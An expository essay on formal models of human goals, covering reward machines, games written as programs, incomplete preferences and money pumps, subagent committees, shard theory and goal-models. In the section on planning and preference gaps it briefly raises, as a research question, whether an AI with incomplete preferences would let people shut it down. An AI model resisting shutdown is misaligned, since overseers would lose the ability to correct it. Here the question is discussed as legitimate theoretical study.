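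A *reward machine* is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them and rewards for the moves. A reward machine for returning borrowed books needs two states, "nothing owed" and "book owed". Borrowing a book moves it to "book owed", and returning the book moves it back. If the reward is 1 for returning a book and 0 for borrowing one, the borrower does best by repeatedly borrowing and returning books without reading them. Changing the reward for borrowing to −1 fixes this, because a returned book then totals 0 and a kept book totals −1.

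Abel and Ho describe a runner with the same problem. She is training for a marathon and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she is also averse to getting slower, her best strategy is to repeatedly get slower and then faster.

Once the description of the present includes the machine's state, the reward is Markov again. The decorator's machine would have three states before the second room is painted: nothing painted, first room blue, and first room green. So a reward machine is a systematic way to give an agent the memory its goal requires.

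A *reward-producing program* reads a history and calculates a score. The borrower's program might be:

kept = number of books returned within three weeks
late = number of books returned after that
lost = number of books never returned
score = kept − 2 × late − 10 × lost

A program can also keep a count of any size by adding one for each new item. If the woman borrowed several books at once, a reward machine with six states could keep track of up to five loans, but no machine with a fixed number of states could handle every possible number.

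### Games that people made up

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, tested whether programs can describe goals that people invent. They built a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked adults online to make up a single-player game to play there. After exclusions, they had 98 games. The researchers translated each description by hand into a small programming language. Every program had to define what counts as playing the game and how to score it, and could include instructions for setting up the room or ending the game.

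Many of the games depended on patterns over time. One involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The block's final position can't show whether the player stayed on the rug.

The programs contained 126 different structures, such as "the player holds an object at some point", ignoring which particular objects the players used. The five most common structures made up nearly half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. So people built their games largely from shared structures but often added something new. They also used common sense about objects. For example, nobody made up a game about stacking balls.

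The researchers then built a model to generate new games. They made damaged versions of the human games by randomly replacing parts of their programs, and trained a scoring function to tell the two apart using 89 features. An evolutionary search repeatedly changed and recombined programs, keeping those that scored well while preserving variety. Some of the resulting games, which the researchers called "matched", had the same broad features as a human game. Others had combinations of features that no human game had.

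A hundred new participants rated games without knowing where the games came from, giving 892 evaluations on seven five-point scales. The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any scale, including how human-like, creative or fun they were. The unmatched games scored about 1.4 points lower than the human games for being human-like and about 1 point lower for being easy to understand.

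This is some evidence that the programs capture what makes such games seem human, but it doesn't rule out a difference. The raters didn't agree with one another very well. On the human-like scale, the estimated gap between human and matched games was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.27, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.7.

The study's choice of goals is a bigger limitation. Participants had to include a scoring system, so every goal was scorable. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement, but that assumes one can already tell when someone has achieved it. They dropped six games for being unclear or underspecified, and two others for being too complex. They also admit that translating goals into programs by hand involves some arbitrary choices, and that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.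 Doing good and raising a child well are much more like doing well in school than like throwing blocks from a rug.

### What a language can express and how easily one can plan in it

A goal also has to be usable. Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what they can express and by how much their form helps with planning. Markov rewards do badly on expressiveness but help with planning because they allow *dynamic programming*, a method that starts from the last step and works backwards, storing the best choice for each situation.

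Suppose a decorator has a corridor of 20 rooms and five colours, and cares only that neighbouring rooms go well together. There are 5²⁰ ways to paint the corridor, or about 95 trillion. But to choose the colour of any room, she needs to know only the colour of the one before it, so she can work backwards from the last room and find the best scheme in about 500 comparisons instead of checking them all.

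If she also wants every colour to appear somewhere, she has to remember which colours she has used, and the number of comparisons rises to about 16,000. If the corridor's value depends irregularly on the full order of colours, she has to remember the whole sequence so far, and dynamic programming doesn't reduce the number of comparisons at all. Richer goals are harder to plan for mainly because the planner has to remember more.

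Abel and Ho's comparison, which they don't claim is complete, includes these languages:

| Goal language | What it can express | Help with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The baseline | Allows dynamic programming |
| Strict priorities, where the second matters only when the first is tied | More than the baseline | Doesn't allow dynamic programming |
| Satisficing, or aiming for "good enough" | More than the baseline | Unknown |
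| Temporal logic | More than the baseline, including patterns in time | Allows dynamic programming and logical combination |
| Reward-producing programs | More than the baseline, including patterns in time and goals built from parts | Varies |

Temporal logic seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it can express patterns over time and still allows dynamic programming. A program may be easy or very hard to plan for, depending on what it computes.

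An explicit language also lets people combine goals before they plan. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has one good route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. It would do better to combine the goals into "get all three" and then look for a route. Similarly, a woman who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can't just average a hard training schedule with a week of rest.

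### Patterns a person can't state in advance

All of these languages require a decision about what to remember. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that the goal determines this. They define a goal as a preference over probability distributions of whole experiences, and suggest that an agent groups together experiences that do not differ with respect to its goal. If you only want to walk to the park, all the routes there belong in one group. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form a separate group.

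Adding memory works well for the decorator, whose goal depends on the colour of the first room. But a gardener who doesn't yet know what would make her garden beautiful can't tell which facts about its past to track. If the goal determines what to remember, adding memory can't make up for a goal she hasn't finished forming.

The gardener's goal may still be a pattern even if she can't state it. People can hear that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical without knowing what rule it breaks. Perhaps she would likewise recognize the right garden if she saw it grow over a few years. If she judged many such gardens consistently, a modeller could look for a program that gave the same verdicts, and could reasonably say that the program described what she had wanted all along.

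For goals that are hard to pin down, Davidson and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution over programs instead of a single program. The gardener might think there is a 60% chance that she wants something in flower all year and a 40% chance that she wants one spectacular month in June. This again treats vagueness as uncertainty, which works well if there is a fact about what she wants for her to discover.

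A parent's goals for a child often fit this view less well. Suppose a father hopes his daughter will become a musician, but she takes up football. Watching her play, he comes to value loyalty to a team, which he had never thought about. If she had taken up the violin, he would have come to value something else. The values by which he judges her upbringing depend on how it went, so there may be no single pattern he was looking for from the start.

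One could try to include this in the goal by giving a history a score of 1 if the father is satisfied with how he raised his daughter once she has grown up. This is a valid utility function over histories, but he could also score 1 by lowering his standards until anything satisfied him, and he would surely not count that as raising her well.

Davidson's participants faced a small version of this situation. They could try out their games in the simulated room and revise them before submitting, and the researchers analysed the revised version if there was one. So the programs describe goals that people had already settled on, and the study can't show what form those goals had beforehand.

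I think the pattern view is right about someone like the gardener, if her judgements are stable, and wrong about the father's goal as a whole, though it may be right about parts of it. He can decide before his daughter is born that he will keep his promises to her and never humiliate her, and temporal logic can express both rules without specifying who she should become.

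## The view that human preferences are incomplete, conflicting and tied to context

The father who hoped for a musician had never compared a musical childhood with a sporting one. A utility function has to rank the two, even if it ranks them as equally good. Some philosophers and economists think that people often have no ranking of two options, and that a good model should leave those options unranked. Others add that the preferences people do have conflict with each other or depend on context.

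### A raise that settles nothing

The woman who wants to do good has two job offers, one teaching adults to read at a college and the other running activities in a care home. Each job pays £30,000. She has visited both places and thought hard about the choice for a week, and she prefers neither job. Then the college adds £500 to its offer. She would rather teach for £30,500 than for £30,000, but she still doesn't prefer the teaching job to the care home job.

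If she had been indifferent, the £500 would have decided the matter, because she would have valued the two original jobs exactly equally:

u(teaching at £30,000) = u(care home)
u(teaching at £30,500) > u(teaching at £30,000)
therefore u(teaching at £30,500) > u(care home)

Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. The woman neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them, so she has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

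Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills with choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one pot makes it the better pot, but adding a dollar to the egg may not help someone choose between the egg and the album. He uses the contrast to argue that a person's preferences can be incomplete even if she always ends up choosing something, because she may choose arbitrarily.

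Being unsure which job is better doesn't explain the woman's behaviour, though a defender of utility functions might say it does. If she maximised expected utility, she would already have preferred one job unless both had the same expected utility, in which case the £500 would have made her prefer one, however uncertain she was.

She may also not have finished comparing them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. He likens a person to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums in advance. On this account, someone's preferences are not incomplete merely because she has never thought about the care home. The small-improvement argument applies only to someone who has made the comparison and still has no ranking. Many unfinished goals involve comparisons the person has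 not yet made, so the argument applies to fewer of them than it first seems.

Unstable choices are weaker evidence of incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same two options repeatedly often choose differently on different occasions. Their choices also shift systematically with how the options are presented, which random noise around a complete ranking wouldn't explain. Even so, a person might waver because she is indifferent or distracted. Unlike the £500 test, wavering alone doesn't distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference.

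### Parity and partial utility

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that options like the two jobs can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. In one of her arguments, the college instead offers a dreadful teaching job, with a bullying manager and no pupils who want to learn. The care home job is obviously better, so the two are comparable. The teaching job then improves in tiny steps until it matches the real offer. Chang argues that no tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the real jobs must be comparable too. The argument has the same form as the puzzle about removing grains from a heap until it isn't a heap, which is a reason to be wary of it.

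Parity and incomparability are equivalent under the axioms, since in both cases the woman neither ranks one job above the other nor ranks them equally. They describe her differently, though, because parity means that she has successfully compared the jobs and found reasons for choosing either.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann worked out how much of utility theory holds without the completeness axiom. If the other axioms take a suitable form, some function still gives the higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers. But a higher number no longer means that she prefers the option. The care home could get a number above both teaching jobs, below both or between them, and the function would fit her preferences equally well.

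A more informative model represents her with a set of such functions, and she counts as preferring an option only when all of them rank it higher. Gustafsson relays an example of Aumann's in which a man prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if tea is very likely. Somewhere in between he has no preference, and there need be no exact probability at which he switches. Suppose coffee is worth 0 and tea is worth 1, and the functions in his set place cocoa anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. He then prefers cocoa when the chance of tea is below 40% and the lottery when it is above 60%. Between those figures he has no preference, whereas the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff had a single switching point.

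Incompleteness also limits what a reward can express, since the reward hypothesis assumes that a person can compare any two outcomes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that this excludes anyone who finds happiness and justice incomparable, or who has no common measure for a walk on the beach and breakfast. They quote Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. A reward total imposes one such respect on every comparison, because two numbers are always either equal or one is larger.

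Adding memory fixed the decorator's reward for matching rooms, but it doesn't solve this problem. A reward that depends on everything the woman has ever done can reproduce the choices she actually makes, but it still assigns each job a number, so some tiny raise would break any tie.

### Trading down by a roundabout route

Gaps in a person's preferences seem to expose them to losing money. Suppose the woman has accepted the teaching job at £30,500. A recruiter offers to swap it for the care home job, and since she doesn't prefer teaching, she may agree. He then offers to swap the care home job for teaching at £30,000, and she may agree again. She is now back in the teaching job, earning £500 a year less. If she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, this happens one time in four.

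This trap is milder than the one with the concert ticket, where the woman preferred every swap she made. The woman offered the jobs could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Gustafsson, who credits the scheme to Chang, calls it *non-forcing* and notes that it makes a poor business plan. The recruiter may only end up giving her one job in exchange for another.

Thornley proposes a policy that avoids the trap completely, which is never to choose an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up teaching at £30,500, the woman won't accept it at £30,000, but she may still take the care home job and stay there.

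The policy would be unattractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences, but Thornley shows that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later offers and choices. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, which she would do only if at least one of them was no worse than X. Now suppose the policy forbids Y because it is worse than X, leaving her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are then worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

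Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the claim, common in AI safety, that any sufficiently capable agent must maximise expected utility or else needlessly give up things it values. Such losses don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and money-pump arguments need further assumptions. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the theorem's other three axioms assume completeness, so they are also in doubt if people are permitted to have gaps in their preferences.

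*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a general rule of choice. It extends a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rationality requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so preferences need not be complete or fully transitive. The two jobs meet this condition, but the three theatre tickets don't. Bradley's rule first discards every option to which the agent prefers another, then discards anything she finds exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker, by which the agent avoids any currently acceptable plan that another acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who plans ahead in this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and the result extends to choices under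 uncertainty.

### Whether the past should count

Gustafsson had considered policies of this kind and rejected them. When the recruiter offers teaching at £30,000 in exchange for the care home, the job at £30,500 is no longer available, and Gustafsson thinks only the options still open should guide a choice. The woman has no preference between those, so she isn't irrational if she takes the lower-paid teaching job.

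Gustafsson argues, however, that her mistake was the first swap, which might have led to a worse job than the one she had and could not have led to one she preferred. He concludes that a person with gaps in her preferences should never give up a sure thing for a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything better.

That keeps her safe from the recruiter's two swaps, but it makes her vulnerable to a longer scheme. Suppose she has the teaching job at £30,000 and knows that these four offers are coming, with each later offer arriving only if she refuses the one before:

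| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Teaching at £29,500 | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Teaching at £29,000 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Care home at £30,000 | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Care home at £29,500 | She keeps teaching at £30,000 |

Suppose too that none of these pay differences is large enough to settle the choice between teaching and the care home. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she could go either way. Accepting the third offer would put her in the care home at £30,000. Refusing it might leave her there at £29,500 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to £30,000 there, so she would accept it as a precaution. The second offer is therefore a choice between teaching at £29,000 and the care home at £30,000, and again she could go either way. Accepting the first offer would have her teaching at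 £29,500. Refusing it might leave her teaching at £29,000 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to teaching at £29,500, so she accepts it and gives up £500 that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

Thornley's policy also defeats this scheme. By the fourth offer she has turned down the care home at £30,000, so she won't take it at £29,500. She knows this from the start, so refusing every offer carries no risk and she has no reason to pay.

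The dispute is over whether she may take the refused offer into account when she chooses. A second woman with the same preferences who faces only the last choice, between teaching at £30,000 and the care home at £29,500, may take either job. The first woman now has the same options, but the policy lets her take only one. Gustafsson asks what could make the other choice irrational for her. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to leave it, but he sees no such requirement.

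He is probably right that there is no such requirement, but the woman doesn't need one. If she has the habit and knows she has it, she can predict her later choices correctly. Gustafsson means his argument to cover even her, because he holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do afterwards. On his view, she acts irrationally if she swaps teaching at £30,500 for the care home, even when she is certain to stay there. That is hard to believe, because she could have taken the care home without any fault if someone had offered her those two jobs side by side.

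The habit depends on memory. If she forgets what she turned down, she is in the same position as the second woman, and a coin toss may cost her £500. If she knows that she forgets, she has to take precautions, and the four offers will work on her. Thornley's reply therefore defeats Gustafsson's argument only for an agent that remembers. She doesn't need to remember much. She could write "not for less than £30,500" on the back of the contract, and people commonly remember the best offer they refused for a house or a job.

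Memory doesn't help against some newer arguments, which use lotteries instead of a series of trades. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, starts from the principle that someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one prize in the first to at least one prize in the second. It would be odd to prefer one raffle to another while preferring none of its prizes to any of the other's. He shows that someone with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, combine a version of the principle with a weak condition about individuals, that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They conclude that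 these two principles, with a few modest assumptions, rule out many kinds of incompleteness in what is good for people or morally good.

These arguments are harder to answer than the money pumps, because a defender of incomplete preferences has to reject a principle that seems innocuous. They bear on the woman mainly if she lacks a preference because the two jobs have no definite ranking by how much good they would do. She might instead think there is such a ranking and still not have a preference that follows it.

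### A person as a committee

A person's preferences may be incomplete because the person wants several things and has no fixed way to trade them off. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once proposed modelling an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a change only if it lowers no subagent's utility.

In the woman's case, one subagent might score teaching 10 and the care home 4, while the other scores them 4 and 10. An extra £500 adds 1 to both subagents' scores for either job. Both therefore favour a raise, but the second still scores teaching with the raise at 5, below the care home's 10, so the committee has the same gap in its preferences as she does. A raise of £3,500 would add 7, bringing the second subagent's score for teaching to 11, and both subagents would then prefer teaching.

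The model also explains why people tend to keep what they have. The first subagent blocks the woman's move from teaching to the care home, and the second blocks the reverse move. Wentworth took the idea partly from financial markets, where traders with different utility functions make only the exchanges that suit both sides.

A committee of this kind can reproduce any transitive preferences over a finite list of options, however many gaps they have. That makes it a convenient notation, but it also means that a good fit is no evidence that a person contains separate parts. The committee's rule also governs only changes from one option to another, so it doesn't determine which offer the woman should accept when she has neither job yet.

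Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with gaps can do better, by the standards of its own members, if it fills them in. They illustrate this with themselves sharing a pizza:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
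| Lorell | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so together they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. Similarly, the woman prefers the higher-paid teaching job to the lower-paid one but has no preference between the care home and either teaching job.

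Wentworth and Lorell could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose, using invented odds, that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. Without the contract they refuse both offers, so Wentworth averages 1.5 and Lorell averages 2. With the contract they accept both, so they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, and each averages 0.5 more.

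If the second kind of evening is three times as common as the first, the full contract is bad for Lorell, whose average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by deciding at random, when they sign, whether Lorell gives up his veto. If the probability that he does is 1/3, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and the only net change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell then each average 0.25 more than with no contract. Whatever the draw, anchovy and pepperoni are the only pair between which the committee can still lack a preference. Both then rank above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee that takes every such opportunity ends up maximising a single utility function.

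They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The subagents may disagree about how likely future offers are. The value of a topping can also change as time runs out or news arrives. And their committee is strangely short-sighted, because it considers future offers when it writes the contract but not when it decides whether to accept a trade.

Much of the gain from filling gaps in preferences comes from looking ahead, which an agent can do without filling them. If an agent feels free to choose either of two options it hasn't ranked, as Petersen's agents do, it won't settle for mushroom pizza when it knows it can get pepperoni. It will end up with anchovy or pepperoni, without having to rank those two. It is also hard for a person to enforce a bargain between their own conflicting preferences. Two housemates can hold each other to an agreement, but a man who resolves on Monday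 to put his family before his ambition next time may fail to do so on Friday.

### Whether planning fills the gaps

Wentworth was not satisfied with Petersen's answer. In a comment on the post, he argued that such an agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. The gaps in its preferences would then close at the start instead of gradually.

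Petersen replied that choosing an option isn't the same as preferring it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, an observer can predict where it will end up, even though the mule had no preference for water and may walk to the hay tomorrow. In the same way, the woman might take the care home job this year and choose teaching if the same two offers came again.

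He is right about what the woman's preferences are, which is the important question when describing a person. Wentworth was asking about behaviour after the plan is in place, because he wanted to know whether an AI with gaps in its preferences would let people shut it down, which depends on that later behaviour.

Petersen also examined agents that meet options they had never imagined. New options can force such an agent to favour one of two incomparable options, because it must avoid anything worse than what it has already refused. But he proved that if the options fall into classes, where two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class, the agent can always choose freely among a set containing at least one option from each class.

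The woman would take a very well-paid teaching job over either an ordinary one or the care home, so it is comparable with both, but those two are not comparable with each other. Once such a job is on her list, her options no longer divide into separate classes, and this guarantee no longer applies. Most people's preference gaps probably close when the difference in price is large enough, which limits how many of them the theorem covers.

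### Values that depend on the setting

A model that treats a person as a committee of subagents keeps the same subagents, with the same utilities, in every situation. Some AI safety researchers think that human values are less orderly than that. On their account, which they call shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions that particular contexts activate and that experience strengthens or weakens. A nurse may be brisk on the ward and patient with his daughter at bedtime. Shard theory explains this by saying that the two settings activate different values, rather than by looking for a fixed exchange rate between efficiency and patience that he applies in both.

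Steiner's context agents move to a new context by choosing an action, whereas the ward affects the nurse without his choosing one. The account also allows his values to change with practice, which the context-agent and committee models do not. It therefore fits the father who came to value loyalty to a team by watching his daughter play football.

Defenders of this view appeal partly to evolution. Friendship, play and love presumably spread because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people care about their friends and not about their number of descendants. Selection for a single outcome produced many separate attachments. This is decent evidence against the idea that humans have a simple utility function, but much weaker evidence against a complicated one, which could include a term for each attachment.

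Critics object that an agent able to reflect won't keep preferences that are incomplete, conflicting and tied to context. They argue that once the agent notices these problems, it will see that it could get more of what it wants by resolving them, and its preferences will look increasingly like a utility function.

The objection is persuasive when what a person does in one setting defeats his aims in another. If the nurse takes extra shifts to pay for family holidays and then cancels the holidays because of the shifts, he has a reason to change, and he can recognise it both at work and at home. But he loses nothing by being brisk on the ward and patient at home. As with the person who values a red ball more highly on Tuesdays, an observer can call this difference a conflict only by assuming that the setting shouldn't matter to the nurse.

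Reflection also depends on context. If the nurse thinks about his life on a quiet Sunday evening, he might settle his conflicting preferences differently than he would at the end of a night shift, because different concerns come to mind. Even after reflecting, he may not want a complete set of trade-offs. Defenders of the view ask whether you would take a pill that made you maximise one simple, fixed utility function. Someone who cares about many things can refuse because the pill would make her stop caring about most of them. The question is a little unfair, because critics needn't claim that the function would be simple, but it shows that people can decide on reflection to keep a value as well as to give it up for consistency. Experiments are needed to find out how far people correct their inconsistencies.

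### What a gap leaves undecided

A model that allows gaps in a person's preferences describes hard choices as people experience them, including the fact that a small raise doesn't make them easier. It also lets the woman help her pupils or the residents of a care home without first inventing an exchange rate between them. But it can't establish which job she should take or predict which she will take. It rules out teaching for £30,000 when she could teach for £30,500, but little else. She has to choose some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin, following a friend's advice or accepting whichever offer arrived first.

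If she accepts the first offer she receives and then keeps that job, her whole career may depend on the order in which the letters arrive. Two women with identical preferences could spend their lives in different jobs, each unwilling to swap with the other. Their preferences alone would not explain the difference, and a modeller who saw only their choices might wrongly conclude that they wanted different things.

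This dependence on history can look arbitrary in a career, but much less so in a family. A couple without children may have no preference among the children they could have. Once their daughter is born, they wouldn't exchange her for another child, even a slightly healthier one. The committee model fits this refusal, but it would fit a reluctance to swap pizzas equally well. Under Wentworth and Lorell's contract, the couple would agree in advance to certain exchanges to get a better result on average, and few parents would regard that as an improvement by their own standards. A defender of utility functions can say that meeting their daughter changed the outcomes, so that "this child, whom we know" is now worth more than any stranger. That describes the couple's choices correctly but doesn't explain why knowing her made the difference.

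## The view that people pursue ideals and practices that no ranking describes

Several writers think that rankings leave out some of the content of human goals in general, not only of parents' attachment to a child. They look for this content in people's ideals, in their reasons, and in activities whose standards people learn by taking part.

### A picture of the world as it should be

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes describing an agent's goals with *goal-models* instead of utility functions. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as the agent's model of the world, but it represents the world as the agent wants it to be. For example, a gardener has one picture of her garden as it is in March and another of the garden she wants. She can compare the two, see that the far wall is bare, and plant something there. She can also ask how far apart the pictures are and whether she is bringing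 them closer, whereas a utility function only gives her a number for each garden.

The idea comes from predictive processing, a theory of the mind that treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what a person will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what she will do.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". An economist's utility function might depend on a basket of goods, and a philosopher's on how well each person's life goes. These inputs are simple enough for the function to score almost any possible world. But someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a sense of the ideal, including how its parts fit together, and keeps moving towards it. He can't judge the cathedral by adding up a few simple features, and he may be unable to say how far a very different one falls short.

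"Shallow" describes the functions people usually write down, but not every possible function. The shopper's ratings for fish, beef and wine already depended on how the parts of a dinner went together, and a function could rate whole cathedrals in the same way. But nobody could hope to write a function that covered every cathedral, and the architect only needs to know the cathedral he is building.

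Ngo calls the idea "inchoate" and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is. He is dissatisfied with defining one by the predictions it produces. He compares this to defining a parliament by the laws it produces, when the interesting part is how its members reach a compromise. A world-model may likewise consist of many smaller models that sometimes disagree. For example, one part of the gardener's picture might have roses, which need sun, beside the bench, while another part has deep shade there.

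A *probabilistic dependency graph* is a formal model whose parts can conflict in this way. The standard way to get one set of predictions from it is to find the probabilities that conflict least with all the parts together. Ngo is suspicious of a single overall measure of conflict and would prefer most conflicts to be settled locally, just as the gardener can move the bench without reconsidering the pond.

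### Steering towards a target

Ngo connects goal-models with a distinction that Demski drew in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each, and needs only its final choice to be good. A control process, such as the heat-seeking missile in Demski's example, follows a single path, and every step affects what it can do next. Demski gives examples of the distinction but doesn't formally define it, and he says he is still somewhat confused about it.

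A rocket fixed on a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks a chief executive steers a company in much the same way. A school student who hopes to run a company one day is too far from the target to steer, so she has to choose between plans according to how likely each is to succeed. A musician steers while practising, but he first had to choose an instrument and then a piece.

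A commenter replied that choosing a career still counts as control in Demski's sense, because the student can try only one. An example of selection would be a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for her coach and keeps the one the coach likes best. Demski's own discussion suggests that a choice can involve both. A chess program searches through many imagined moves and then plays one in a real game, so it is a controller with a selection process inside it. Similarly, the student selects among imagined careers and then pursues one.

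Parents also get a single path through their daughter's childhood, and they can respond when she is miserable at school without ranking whole childhoods. They may not even need to picture the adult they hope to raise, since Demski points out that a controller can work without representing its target. He compares plants to very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things without containing the goal. Steering may therefore describe how people pursue unfinished goals better than Ngo's cathedral example does, because the architect already has his ideal.

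### Keeping up an identity

The student needs some standard for choosing between plans. Ngo suggests that it comes from another control process, in which people maintain identities such as "I'm a good person" or "people love me". They choose goals and plans that fit these identities and avoid evidence against them. On this account, the outermost target is an identity, and steering toward it comes before selecting between plans.

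This would explain how the woman who wants to do good can choose teaching without calculating how much good it does, since teaching is the kind of thing she sees herself doing. But she could also keep believing she is a good person by never checking whether her pupils can read. She would hardly count that as doing good, so her identity may explain what she does without being the standard she wants to meet.

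One reader asked where identities come from and what makes one better than another. Someone replied in the comments that people prefer identities that fit the ones they already have, and that this chain of preferences goes back to whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded. Once settled, an identity can survive severe punishment, and some people endure torture without giving theirs up. This explains how someone came to have an identity, but she might still wonder whether it is a good one to keep.

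### Imitating success

If a goal is a kind of prediction, one could pursue it by assuming success and doing what a successful person would probably do. Another commenter on *On Goal-Models* pointed out that *decision transformers* work like this. These programs learn from records of past play to predict how games unfold. Given the assumption that the player eventually wins, the program makes the moves it predicts. It needs no utility function and may have no way to output its chance of winning, but it plays decently and requires little computation.

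The method doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90 of 100 pupils take an ordinary class and 60% of them pass the exam, while the other 10 have a private tutor and 90% of them pass. Of the 63 pupils who pass, 54 took the class. An agent that copies a randomly chosen successful pupil will take the class about 86% of the time, even if a tutor would improve its chances.

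Such an agent also can't tell what causes success from what accompanies it. Perhaps the tutored pupils passed because their parents had more time to help. Its choices also depend on how it expects to act later. A chess move that works only with skilful play afterwards will look poor to an agent that expects to play like an average person. The commenter thinks humans share these faults, since they often ask what someone would normally do in their position instead of what would work. An architect who simply did what he imagined the builder of a great cathedral doing could go wrong in all these ways.

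### Why the form of a goal matters

A further comment used a distinction from the philosopher Gottlob Frege to compare utility functions with goal-models. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they pick it out in different ways. Similarly, a computer program and a complete table of its outputs give the same results, but the program also contains the method for producing them. The comment likened a utility function to the table and a goal-model to the program. A person can sometimes derive a ranking from a goal-model, at least for the options in front of her.

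The commenter thought the difference matters most when something that a person's values depend on turns out not to exist. For instance, a man might devote himself to weaving cloth exactly as his ancestors did, then learn that a shop invented the style for tourists. If he had only a score for faithfulness to his ancestors, he would not know how to go on. But if he knew that he also loved the patience the work demanded and the afternoons with his aunt, he could decide which parts were worth keeping.

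### Values that describe as well as evaluate

Philosophers call a concept *thick* when it both describes and evaluates. Calling a visit kind, for example, expresses approval and also describes what the visit was like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept. They give beauty, humour and health as examples of thick ones, and argue that people build their preferences out of judgements about such qualities.

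Applying such a concept can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with existing work in the field. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a modeller can treat values as simple features of an outcome, like its price or colour.

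They propose modelling a decision in three stages, *evaluate, commensurate, then decide*. Say a carpenter's neighbour proudly shows him a home-made chair with a cracked leg. The carpenter could praise it, point out the crack, or offer to help mend it. He first evaluates these options for kindness and honesty, using a separate procedure for each value. Praise would be pleasant but dishonest, bluntly pointing out the crack would be honest but unpleasant, and offering to help would do fairly well on both. Next, he compares the two values in this situation. Since someone could fall, honesty matters more than it would if the chair were only ugly. This stage can leave some options unranked, as with the two jobs. Finally, he chooses what to do.

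A defender of utility functions could treat kindness and honesty as inputs whose weights vary with the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but object that it still doesn't allow for gaps in the carpenter's preferences and that the total doesn't record his reasons for a trade-off. So thick values don't rule out a utility function, but a modeller would have to understand kindness before the function could be useful.

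### Valuing one thing because of another

A list of utilities can also leave out how a person's values are connected. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it can't express that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

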